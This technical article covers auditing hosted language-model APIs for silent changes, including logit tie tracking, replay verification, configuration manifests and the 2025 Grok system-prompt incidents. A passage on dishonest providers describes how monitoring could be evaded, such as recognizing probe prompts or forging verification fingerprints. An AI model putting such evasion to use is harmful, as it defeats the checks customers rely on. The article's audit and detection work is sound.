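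Rounding creates many exact ties between tokens, which should otherwise be rare, and small variations between runs then decide which token the model outputs. To find prompts that lead to such ties, called border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so a customer has to search again for each model.

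After finding a border input, the customer records which tokens it produces. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old sample but not in the new one, or the reverse. An unchanged endpoint can also set it off, if by chance the new sample lacks one of the tied tokens. With $k$ equally likely tokens, the probability that $n$ samples miss at least one of them is at most

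$$m(n) = k\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^n$$

For $n_1$ old samples and $n_2$ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $m(n_1) + m(n_2)$. With two tied tokens and 50 old samples, the first term is $2 \times (1/2)^{50}$, which is negligible. With three new samples, the second term is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%, the chance that three fair coin tosses all land on the same side. With ten new samples, it is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%. The bound assumes that the two tokens are equally likely. If one token appears 90% of the time, ten new samples will all show that token about 35% of the time, even when nothing has changed.

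Combining several prompts reduces false alarms without many more requests. If the customer takes three samples from each of five evenly tied prompts, the chance that every prompt returns only one token across its three samples is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%. A real change will probably break most of the ties. Different prompts also react to different changes in the weights, so a change that leaves one tie intact may break another. In the researchers' tests, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

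In practice, the test doesn't require every tie to break. It measures how far the token frequencies for each prompt have moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the result over the prompts. A prompt scores 0.5 if an even tie has collapsed to one of its two tokens, and 1 if all the new tokens are different from the old ones. On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best result for Model Equality Testing was 0.88, at $67 a year.

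### Redirected endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days in early 2026, taking three samples per prompt each day. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this rule, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies used different endpoints and different alarm rules.

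A public record confirms one of the eight changes. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Together AI reported in its changelog for 29 January that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who asked for a model with 7 billion parameters therefore received answers from a newer one with 14 billion. A customer who had tuned prompts and output parsing to the old model could see more failures, even though the newer model may well be better at most tasks.

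Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI's changelog also shows that requests for that model were redirected to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap. This is a guess, because the changelog belongs to a different company.

A changelog is the easiest evidence for a customer to get. Anyone who had read Together AI's changelog would have known the cause and the date without a statistical test. Customers mainly need monitoring for changes that providers don't announce.

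### Checking a host against the published weights

If a model's weights are public, a customer with a suitable GPU can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the host's. This can reveal a host that served an altered model from the start, which a comparison over time would miss.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 prompts to the host once and to the trusted copy 100 times. They then score every answer by how improbable its tokens are under the trusted copy. The most probable token at a position has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, a four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores $\ln(3)/4$, or 0.27.

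For each prompt, the test finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 trusted ones. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its position is 0.83. If the host runs the same model, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host runs a coarser copy that picks less likely tokens, too many will be near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - e_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

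Here $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$ are the positions in increasing order, and $e_i$ is where the $i$-th position would be if they were evenly spread. If four positions are evenly spread, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the sum is zero and the statistic is 0.02. If they are at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the statistic is 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 answers from the host. They simulated hosts that sent a share of requests to a quantized copy of the model, and averaged the detection rate over shares from 0% to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

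| Quantized copy | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, and a third test did no better. Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit copies well, but differences in set-up could explain the different results. Gao's team used 250 answers of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, and compared them token by token. Zhu's team used 100 answers of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and gave Model Equality Testing only the characters. Shorter and less varied answers contain less evidence, so a negative result from 100 short answers doesn't show that the host uses full precision.

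The rank-based test did better on other substitutions. It scored highest in all six trials in which the simulated host secretly added a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training, and it was generally the best at detecting a complete change of model.

On live services, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials. On Hugging Face's service, Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service omitted the space at the beginning of each answer. This shifted every later character by one position, so almost no characters matched in the comparison. When they restored the space, Model Equality Testing's detection rate fell to 21%.

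### How much hosts of one open model differ

Some differences between hosts affect the quality of a model's work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that its open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and built a public test for this, which it describes in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test replays a fixed set of requests on a host and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the calls have the right form.

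vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on vLLM with the published weights. Out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The engineer's first run produced 218 valid calls.

The faults were in vLLM, not the model's weights. First, vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. Second, it converted each empty earlier message into a list, and the prompt template pasted the list's programming notation into the prompt. Third, it required every tool call to have a label such as `functions.search:2`, so when the model wrote `search:2`, vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call.

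After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007). Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't in the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents these errors with extra software that blocks the wrong tokens, but vLLM lacked that software. Moonshot's perfect record is therefore partly due to software that isn't included with the published weights, so a host can run the right model and still fall short of that record.

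Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests in April 2026. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the anomalous scores users had reported. It also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. The new tests cover settings, images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits a new deployment better than hourly monitoring. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests and has a commercial interest in the result, but it has published most of the tests, so hosts can check them.

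Independent comparisons also find gaps between endpoints, though some of these could be due to chance. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and found a range of 9.5 points, or about three questions, on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition. If each endpoint was tested only once, the best and worst of 19 identical endpoints could easily differ by that much. On a broader set of tests, the range was 4.8 points.

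*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports gaps of tens of points between hosts of the same model on harder tasks, but little difference on easy ones. Price didn't predict accuracy. The serving engine could explain part of such gaps, since Pape and colleagues measured a ten-point drop on GSM8K when they moved Llama 3.1 8B to Ollama. Hosts also offer different context windows, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), so a coding assistant moved to another host may have to leave out files it used to include.

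This variety makes it hard to prove that a host has substituted another model. *AgentProv* (2026) found that hosts' own system prompts caused text-based tests to flag honest hosts for substitution. It instead compares which tools a model chooses in a given situation, which depends much less on the system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) still compares text but sets its alarm threshold using many legitimate configurations of the claimed model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that replaced a tenth of its answers.

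A customer whose results have got worse may not care whether the host substituted the model or added a system prompt. If a host adds a system prompt that makes the model worse at programming, a test that ignores system prompts will correctly show that the model was not substituted, but it will not detect the cause of the problem.

### A change is not always a loss

All these tests can show that the output changed, but not what caused the change or whether the model became less capable. Retraining, quantization, a new kernel or an edited system prompt could all trigger the same alarm. In the log-probability study, one flagged endpoint on the host Chutes had started to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before. The researchers think this was a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text.

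More sensitive methods make this problem worse, because a method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will raise alarms for changes that no user would notice. Gao and colleagues point out that a customer can use an automatic grader to mark each answer as pass or fail, instead of measuring how similar two answers are. The test then detects only differences in accuracy, but it needs more samples to detect a small change. For the company in the invented example, this would mean rerunning its 500 tasks.

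The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the service is unchanged either. A one-token prompt sent straight to the endpoint bypasses the customer's harness, so it couldn't have detected any of the three changes to Claude Code in 2026. It also can't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a customer who sent one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing it on any given day.

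Cheap monitoring is still useful to the company. If the endpoint's log probabilities shifted sharply at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the company would know when the change probably happened and have reason to suspect the provider before its own harness. It could then use the task-by-task comparison to check whether the assistant had lost any ability.

### Providers that try to hide a change

A dishonest provider could try to recognize monitoring requests and answer them with the original model. Very short or repetitive prompts are the easiest to recognize. Zhu and colleagues therefore use prompts from real conversations and send each one to the provider only once. They haven't tested their method against a provider who knows how it works. A provider could also serve the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which makes every test less likely to detect the substitution.

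Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to hide anything. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token checks there, but not on OpenAI's own service. Some endpoints also hide the model's reasoning, including the first token, which border-input tracking needs.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that deliberately evading detection would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a large company with many customers who compare results, but less so for a small host that competes mainly on price. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran would be harder to evade, but they need the provider's cooperation.

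## What to log and version so that causes can be told apart

A customer can tell from outside that a service changed at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, but finding out what changed usually requires good records from before and after. The most useful record is a configuration manifest, a versioned record of every component and setting that produced an output. If the provider and the company in the invented case had each saved a manifest on Monday and another on Tuesday, each could compare its two versions line by line.

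### The manifest, field by field

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that one answer can depend on retrieved documents, stored memories, a tool call, a routing decision, a safety policy, the model version and a human reviewer. A log that records only the model's name misses six of these.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash (a short identifying number) of every checkpoint file and of any add-on, such as a LoRA |
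| Tokenizer and prompt template | A hash of each |
| Training lineage | Parent checkpoint, training data, code version, settings and seeds |
| Precision | Number format of the weights, the cache and the arithmetic |
| Serving software | Versions of the engine, compiler and kernels, and the options switched on |
| Hardware | Chip type, how the model is split across chips, and which machine answered |
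| System prompt | The final text the model received, and the version of each part |
| Sampling and effort | Temperature, top-p, seed, output limit and reasoning effort |
| Tools | Their definitions and versions |
| Feature flags | The state of every switch that turns a feature on for some users only |
| Client build | Version of the harness, including its rules for cutting or summarizing context |
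| Routing | Model requested, model that answered, group of servers, and the reason for the choice |

The tokenizer and chat template need their own log entries because a model with the right weights can still fail if the template is wrong. Many of Kimi K2's tool calls failed on vLLM for this reason.

Version numbers don't fully describe the serving software either. *Vosti* (2026), which describes an engine built to give repeatable results, tests four things that servers vary from request to request: the batch size, the size of the pieces they split a long prompt into, whether they read a token as part of the prompt or generate it, and whether they reuse stored work from an earlier prompt. An engineer who wants to reproduce an answer exactly may need to know all four.

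The manifest should record the values the system applied, since these can differ from what the customer expected. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while GPT-5 and most older models default to medium effort. A developer who switches from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting the effort therefore turns reasoning off, and may conclude that the newer model is weaker. Customers can also request a processing class, such as "priority", and the response lists the class OpenAI used, which may differ from the one requested.

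A manifest written only at deployment would miss settings that change while the system is running. Abbas and colleagues note that a system near its resource limits may shorten the context, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a verification step. To save space, the provider can store the stable fields once per deployment under an identifier. It can then log that identifier with each request, along with the fields that vary, such as the machine, batch size, route and number of tokens cut.

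Training lineage is the hardest field to check, because a written description of a training run doesn't prove that the run happened that way. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system in which a company that fine-tunes a model for a client seals a record of the run, and an auditor repeats selected parts of the run. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals bit for bit. Making the training repeatable made each step 9% to 11% slower in the main runs and 13% slower in a separate benchmark. A developer could also use such a record to look for the stage of training at which a model lost an ability.

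### Matching causes to records

| Cause of the drop | Record that would reveal it | Gap if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt checkpoint | Hash taken when the server loads the file | Nobody can tell damage from a weaker release |
| Weight changed in memory | Regular checksums of memory, by machine | A restart destroys the evidence |
| Faulty processor | Machine that handled each request, and its known-answer results | Bad answers seem to occur at random |
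| Serving bug | Engine, compiler and kernel versions, and batch size | Engineers can't rebuild Monday's software to compare |
| Retraining | Weight hash and training lineage | A new hash shows that the weights changed, but not why |
| Lower precision | Number formats in use after loading | The file's hash still matches, so the change goes unnoticed |
| Edited system prompt | Final text sent to the model | Nobody can rerun Monday's prompt |
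| Lower reasoning effort | Effort applied to each request | Shorter reasoning may pass for a weaker model |
| Routing to another model | Model that answered, and the reason | Two models' results blend into one lower average |
| Lost context or a broken tool | Client build, tokens cut, and tool results | A missing file may pass for the model's mistake |
| Changed workload | Type and length of requests, and scores on fixed tests | A harder mix of requests may pass for a worse system |
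| Changed grader | Grader version and saved answers | Nobody can regrade Monday's answers |

Every entry also needs a timestamp, and all timestamps should use the same time zone. The log should include changes that seem unrelated, such as the internal experiment that made Claude Code's caching bug harder to reproduce.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

A change to the system prompt can alter every answer as soon as it goes live, and anyone with access can make one in minutes. xAI had three incidents in 2025 involving the prompts of its chatbot, Grok. They affected Grok's behaviour more than its capability, but a bad prompt can lower capability too, as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt did.

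Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored some sources in February and that xAI blamed an unauthorized change. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison quotes a since-deleted post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

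On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited Grok's prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI wrote that the edit had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It didn't explain who made the edit or how that person got past the review.

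The July incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an ordinary xAI update to code upstream of Grok unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts.

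By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the published history would have misled an outside investigator. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison found that it didn't include a line xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend people. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed the public instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Anyone who compared dates would have found that edit and might have stopped looking. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, but outsiders can't test this without the full prompt.

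xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. Yet on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model (Maginative (2025) reproduces the post). The two statements can both be true if the old instructions brought out a tendency that training had left in the weights. xAI could check by running the same weights with and without those instructions, and then the same instructions on an earlier checkpoint.

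A company can prevent most such incidents by treating the prompt as code. Few people should have permission to change the live version, and the deployment system should reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. The company should also keep every version with its date, author and purpose. The manifest needs the final text that reached the model, because the harmful text in July came from old code and would not have appeared in the history of the current prompt file. If the company publishes its prompts, the public copy should update automatically at each deployment, as Willison recommends.

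### Hashes and signatures

A manifest can identify a file of any size by its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits. Changing "hello" to "Hello", a difference of a single bit, changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the numbers in a file, catches most accidents, but anyone can change two numbers so that the total stays the same. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

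A hash doesn't show who approved the file. An intruder who can replace a checkpoint may also be able to replace the list of hashes stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys, a private one that only the signer has and a public one that anyone can use. Suppose a file's hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. In RSA, a common signature method, the signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can then reverse the step with the public key:

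$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16, \qquad 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The signer publishes 16, and the check returns 4, which matches the file's hash. If somebody swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the check fails, and they can't calculate a new signature without the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice.

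A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved this exact file, which could still be a badly retrained model.

A matching hash proves only which file was stored, and the server may still run the model differently. Two of the 4-bit models tested in *DiFR* came from ordinary 16-bit files that vLLM converted while loading because of a single setting, so the files and their hashes stayed the same. A hash check would also have missed the bug that made vLLM apply Gemma 3's attention window to every layer.

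### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can provide evidence about the software as well as the files, through a procedure called remote attestation. As a machine starts, secure hardware hashes the programs the machine loads and stores the results where the machine's owner can't alter them. To check the machine, a customer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored hashes, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number shows that the reply isn't a copy of an old one.

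Attestation would reveal a changed engine, and a changed settings file if the hardware hashes that too. It would not detect a bug in an approved version. Anthropic itself deployed the software with the compiler fault, so the hashes would have matched its own list of approved software. A chip that multiplies incorrectly may still produce valid signatures. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and whoever approved the software, and can't use attestation on machines that lack the hardware for it.

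### Replay against a trusted copy

Checking the computation itself requires repeating it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the model, architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings completely determine the output, so a verifier can settle a dispute by rerunning the request and checking for an exact match.

This works only if the engine always does its arithmetic in the same order, as with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a fixed order slows the chip by preventing much of its parallel work. The paper's system generates tokens without fixing the order, then verifies them 32 to 64 at a time.

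Other methods tolerate rounding differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, it stores the 128 largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. A cryptographic hash would not work because one differently rounded digit would change it completely. The verifier later runs the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again, and compares the values.

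The most informative measure is how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's scale. When unaltered runs used different chips or attention software, the count never exceeded 28. It was at least 67 with a hidden prompt to praise tacos, and at least 125 with a different model. The alarm threshold was 38. For the provider, the method added 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token on a 13-billion-parameter model. Storing 100,000 exchanges of 4,096 tokens each would take about 3.3 gigabytes, whereas saving the full output of the last layer of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.7 terabytes.

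Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the thresholds after examining the errors in the same experiments, so new set-ups may produce some mistakes. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision, and they expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect. The method also can't verify how the provider chose the tokens. A dishonest provider could write an answer with a cheap model, pass the finished text through the right model once, and submit a valid fingerprint.

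*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, closes that gap by using the seed. Many engines draw a random number for each candidate token, add it to the token's logit, and pick the highest total. This produces the same frequencies as drawing from the softmax. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers and can calculate how far the reported token fell short of the winner:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

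Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ its random number, $T$ the temperature, and $c$ the token the provider reported. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.10, 1.09 and 0.40. The totals are 2.10, 2.09 and 0.40. If the provider reported the second token, $\delta$ is 0.01, which could be a rounding error, but if it reported the third, $\delta$ is 1.70, which is too large for that. Without the seed, an operator could learn very little from seeing the second token, because a correct system picks it 24% of the time.

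The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the verifier and provider used matching set-ups, more than 98% of tokens were identical. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000. It was less reliable for the largest model when the researchers accepted several kinds of chip as honest. Its basic version then missed a temperature set to 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Both were detectable within a few thousand tokens when the hardware and software matched.

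A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. *DiFR* also argues that TOPLOC's single threshold is too crude to detect quantization. When the researchers fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC's saved values were also enough to detect 4-bit weights from a few tokens, so the weakness seems to lie mostly in the threshold.

Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for a trusted copy, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to check the proof.

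Replay helps narrow down the cause of a drop. If a trusted copy run with the manifest's settings produces the same tokens, the provider computed what the manifest specifies, and the investigator can look for the cause in the listed weights, prompts and settings. A mismatch points to damage, a serving bug or an unrecorded change. The trusted copy should run on different software, because two copies of a buggy engine would produce the same errors. Using different software does make the comparison noisier. For the largest model in *DiFR*, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software had about as large an effect as using an 8-bit cache.

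Customers can run these replay checks only on open-weight models, and Token-DiFR also works only if the provider accepts a seed. If the provider doesn't, the customer can still request answers at temperature 0 and check that each token was the most probable one. That would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest provider could evade it by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

### What customers can record themselves

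A customer controls its own side of the exchange and can log all of it. Chishti and colleagues recommend saving the model's name and the time with every test result. The company in the invented case should also keep the exact request its harness assembles, the harness version, and everything the provider returns, including the model name, the reason the answer stopped, the token counts and any log probabilities. OpenAI lets customers attach up to 16 labels to a request, so the company could use one for its manifest's identifier.

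Coding agents need a fuller log because each round depends on the last. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that the program can't reproduce by itself, including each model output. The company can then rerun the harness with the saved outputs in place of the model. If Monday's saved outputs fixed the date parser on Monday but fail in Tuesday's harness, the harness or its tools must have changed, because the second run didn't use the model. Fresh calls to a hosted model are unlikely to repeat a run exactly, so *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the model chooses the same action.

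A dated snapshot is the strongest promise most customers can get that a model will stay the same. According to a copy of OpenAI's compatibility policy at Apidog, the same prompt may work differently on two snapshots of one model, and OpenAI doesn't count this as a breaking change. The policy advises customers to name a fixed version and run their own evaluations. In the forum thread *Model comparison pages*, a developer accuses OpenAI of changing snapshots without notice. This is only an accusation, but a customer could check it against saved test results.

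When OpenAI introduced its `system_fingerprint` field, its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described the field as a code identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected infrastructure updates to change the code perhaps a few times a year. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the request and the code all matched. But in the guide's own demonstration, five requests with the same seed, the same code and a temperature of 0 produced four different texts.

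Developers soon reported other problems with the field. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, one said that four requests to the same model had returned two different codes. In *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, another said the field was empty. Ristea and Mavroudis collected dozens of codes per model in 2026, which is also hard to reconcile with a few updates a year. OpenAI has since archived the guide. On its current reference page, it still presents the code as a way to notice changes to its systems, but doesn't guarantee identical results. Microsoft uses much the same wording for the OpenAI models it hosts, and adds that a higher output limit generally makes answers less repeatable.

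Customers should therefore log the code but not rely on it. If a provider uses several configurations at once, one unfamiliar code means little, but a new code on 40% of Tuesday's answers would be worth investigating. The customer could compare pass rates on the same tasks under the old and new codes. A single code can't show which part of the system changed, but customers could identify the part immediately if providers returned separate codes for the weights, the system prompt and the serving software.

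Public announcements are easy to save, and customers can compare the dates in them with their own results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for example, gives dates for changes to ChatGPT, including the start of GPT-5.6 Sol's rollout on 9 July.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

The full text of the request is the most useful thing to log for reproducing a failure, but it is also the part of the log most likely to contain personal data, passwords or private code. Privacy limits on reading such text slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Removing names and passwords helps protect users, but it changes the tokens, so the edited request may no longer trigger the fault.

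Storing full text is also expensive. At one million requests a day, a one-kilobyte record of settings for each request takes up one gigabyte a day. If the average request has 20,000 tokens of about four characters each, the text adds another 80 gigabytes a day.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the manifest and request settings for years and delete users' text after a few weeks, unless they have agreed to longer storage. The operator can keep its own test prompts and their answers indefinitely, because the prompts contain no private data. It can also store a keyed hash of each user's request, so that it can find the matching record if a user later submits the original text with a complaint.

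Providers have reason to keep parts of the manifest secret, because system prompts and classifier settings could help people evade safeguards, and hardware details could help competitors. Of the eight AI companies listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, and they left out tool descriptions.

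A provider could publish a hash of a secret prompt, so that customers could tell when the prompt changed but couldn't read it. For a setting with few possible values, such as the effort level, the provider would have to add a secret random string before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash every possible value and see which one matched.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can monitor how they operate and identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that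 period.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The invented company's coding assistant is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if an employer used it to score applicants' code.

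Even the provider of a high-risk system could probably comply with Article 12 without keeping everything in the manifest. For most such systems, the article states what the logs must make possible but doesn't list fields such as kernel versions or reasoning effort. An operator that keeps only the logs the law requires may therefore be unable to tell a serving bug from a changed default.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to reporting some of the missing information. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, they must include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't help a customer who is investigating a drop in capability.

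Two voluntary standards also cover record-keeping. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in its 2024 profile for generative AI that organizations list the foundation models they use, with their versions and means of access. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an organization should decide when to record event logs and should record them at least while a system is in use. Neither standard specifies a complete manifest, so operators who want to tell causes apart have to require one in their own procedures and their contracts with providers.

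## How to investigate a sudden drop, step by step

With good records, much of an investigation consists of comparing Monday with Tuesday. The order of work matters because some evidence disappears within hours, and because a cheap early check can make an expensive later one unnecessary. A sensible order is:

1. Save the logs and the running state.
2. Confirm that the drop is real.
3. Find out which users it affects and since when.
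4. Compare those dates with the change log.
5. Replay fixed requests.
6. Swap one component at a time.
7. Bisect the versions of the faulty component.
8. Repair the fault and confirm the recovery.

### From the first alarm to a suspect

Operators should save evidence first, because ordinary operations destroy it. A restart clears the memory in which a weight may have changed, an automatic update replaces the harness, and many logging systems delete detailed records after a few days. The provider should stop sending traffic to one or two affected machines but leave them running. The company in the invented case should switch off automatic updates, copy the installed harness, and save the full requests and answers from both mornings.

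The company then checks the drop with a paired test on a fresh run. If the score is back at 85%, the cause may have been a brief outage or bad luck, but an intermittent fault could also produce this result.

The investigator breaks the results down by model, client version, hardware, region, account and session length to find out which users the drop affects. Comparing this many groups is likely to produce false leads. Among 40 healthy groups, about two will look worse by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The investigator can reduce this risk by searching for a suspicious group in half of the logs and testing it on the other half.

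The start date can show whether the fault is in the customer's software (the client) or the provider's. If every user's results fall in the same hour, whatever client version they run, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If each user's results fall on the day that user updated, the cause is probably in the client. Because users update on different days, a client fault would look like a slow decline on a chart by calendar date, so the investigator should also chart results by client version.

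Next, the investigator lists every change made between the last good result and the first bad one. The company tests each morning, so its window is 24 hours. The list should also include gradual rollouts that began earlier, since one may have reached the company only on Tuesday. A change with a matching date is a plausible cause only if it could have affected the failing requests.

Replaying saved requests is often the quickest way to narrow down the remaining possible causes. The company sends Monday's requests, exactly as the harness assembled them, to Tuesday's endpoint several times each. If the answers are as good as Monday's, the endpoint is probably fine and the new harness is sending something different. A provider can also send the same requests to a specific machine or to a reference implementation.

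Once engineers have identified the faulty component by a swap, they can bisect its versions. A long bisection needs a stricter test than a single comparison. If each of six tests has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 26%, and a single error will make the search end at the wrong change. With a 1% chance of error per test, the risk is about 6%. The engineers should then remove the suspected change from the newest version, check that the score rises, put the change back, and check that the score falls again.

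To confirm recovery, the operator should check that the score has returned to 85%, since a rise to only 83% may mean that a second fault remains. An intermittent fault takes longer to rule out. If a fault had hit 0.8% of requests at random, the operator would need about 373 clean requests in a row to be 95% sure that the rate was no longer that high. Those requests should cover both busy and quiet hours.

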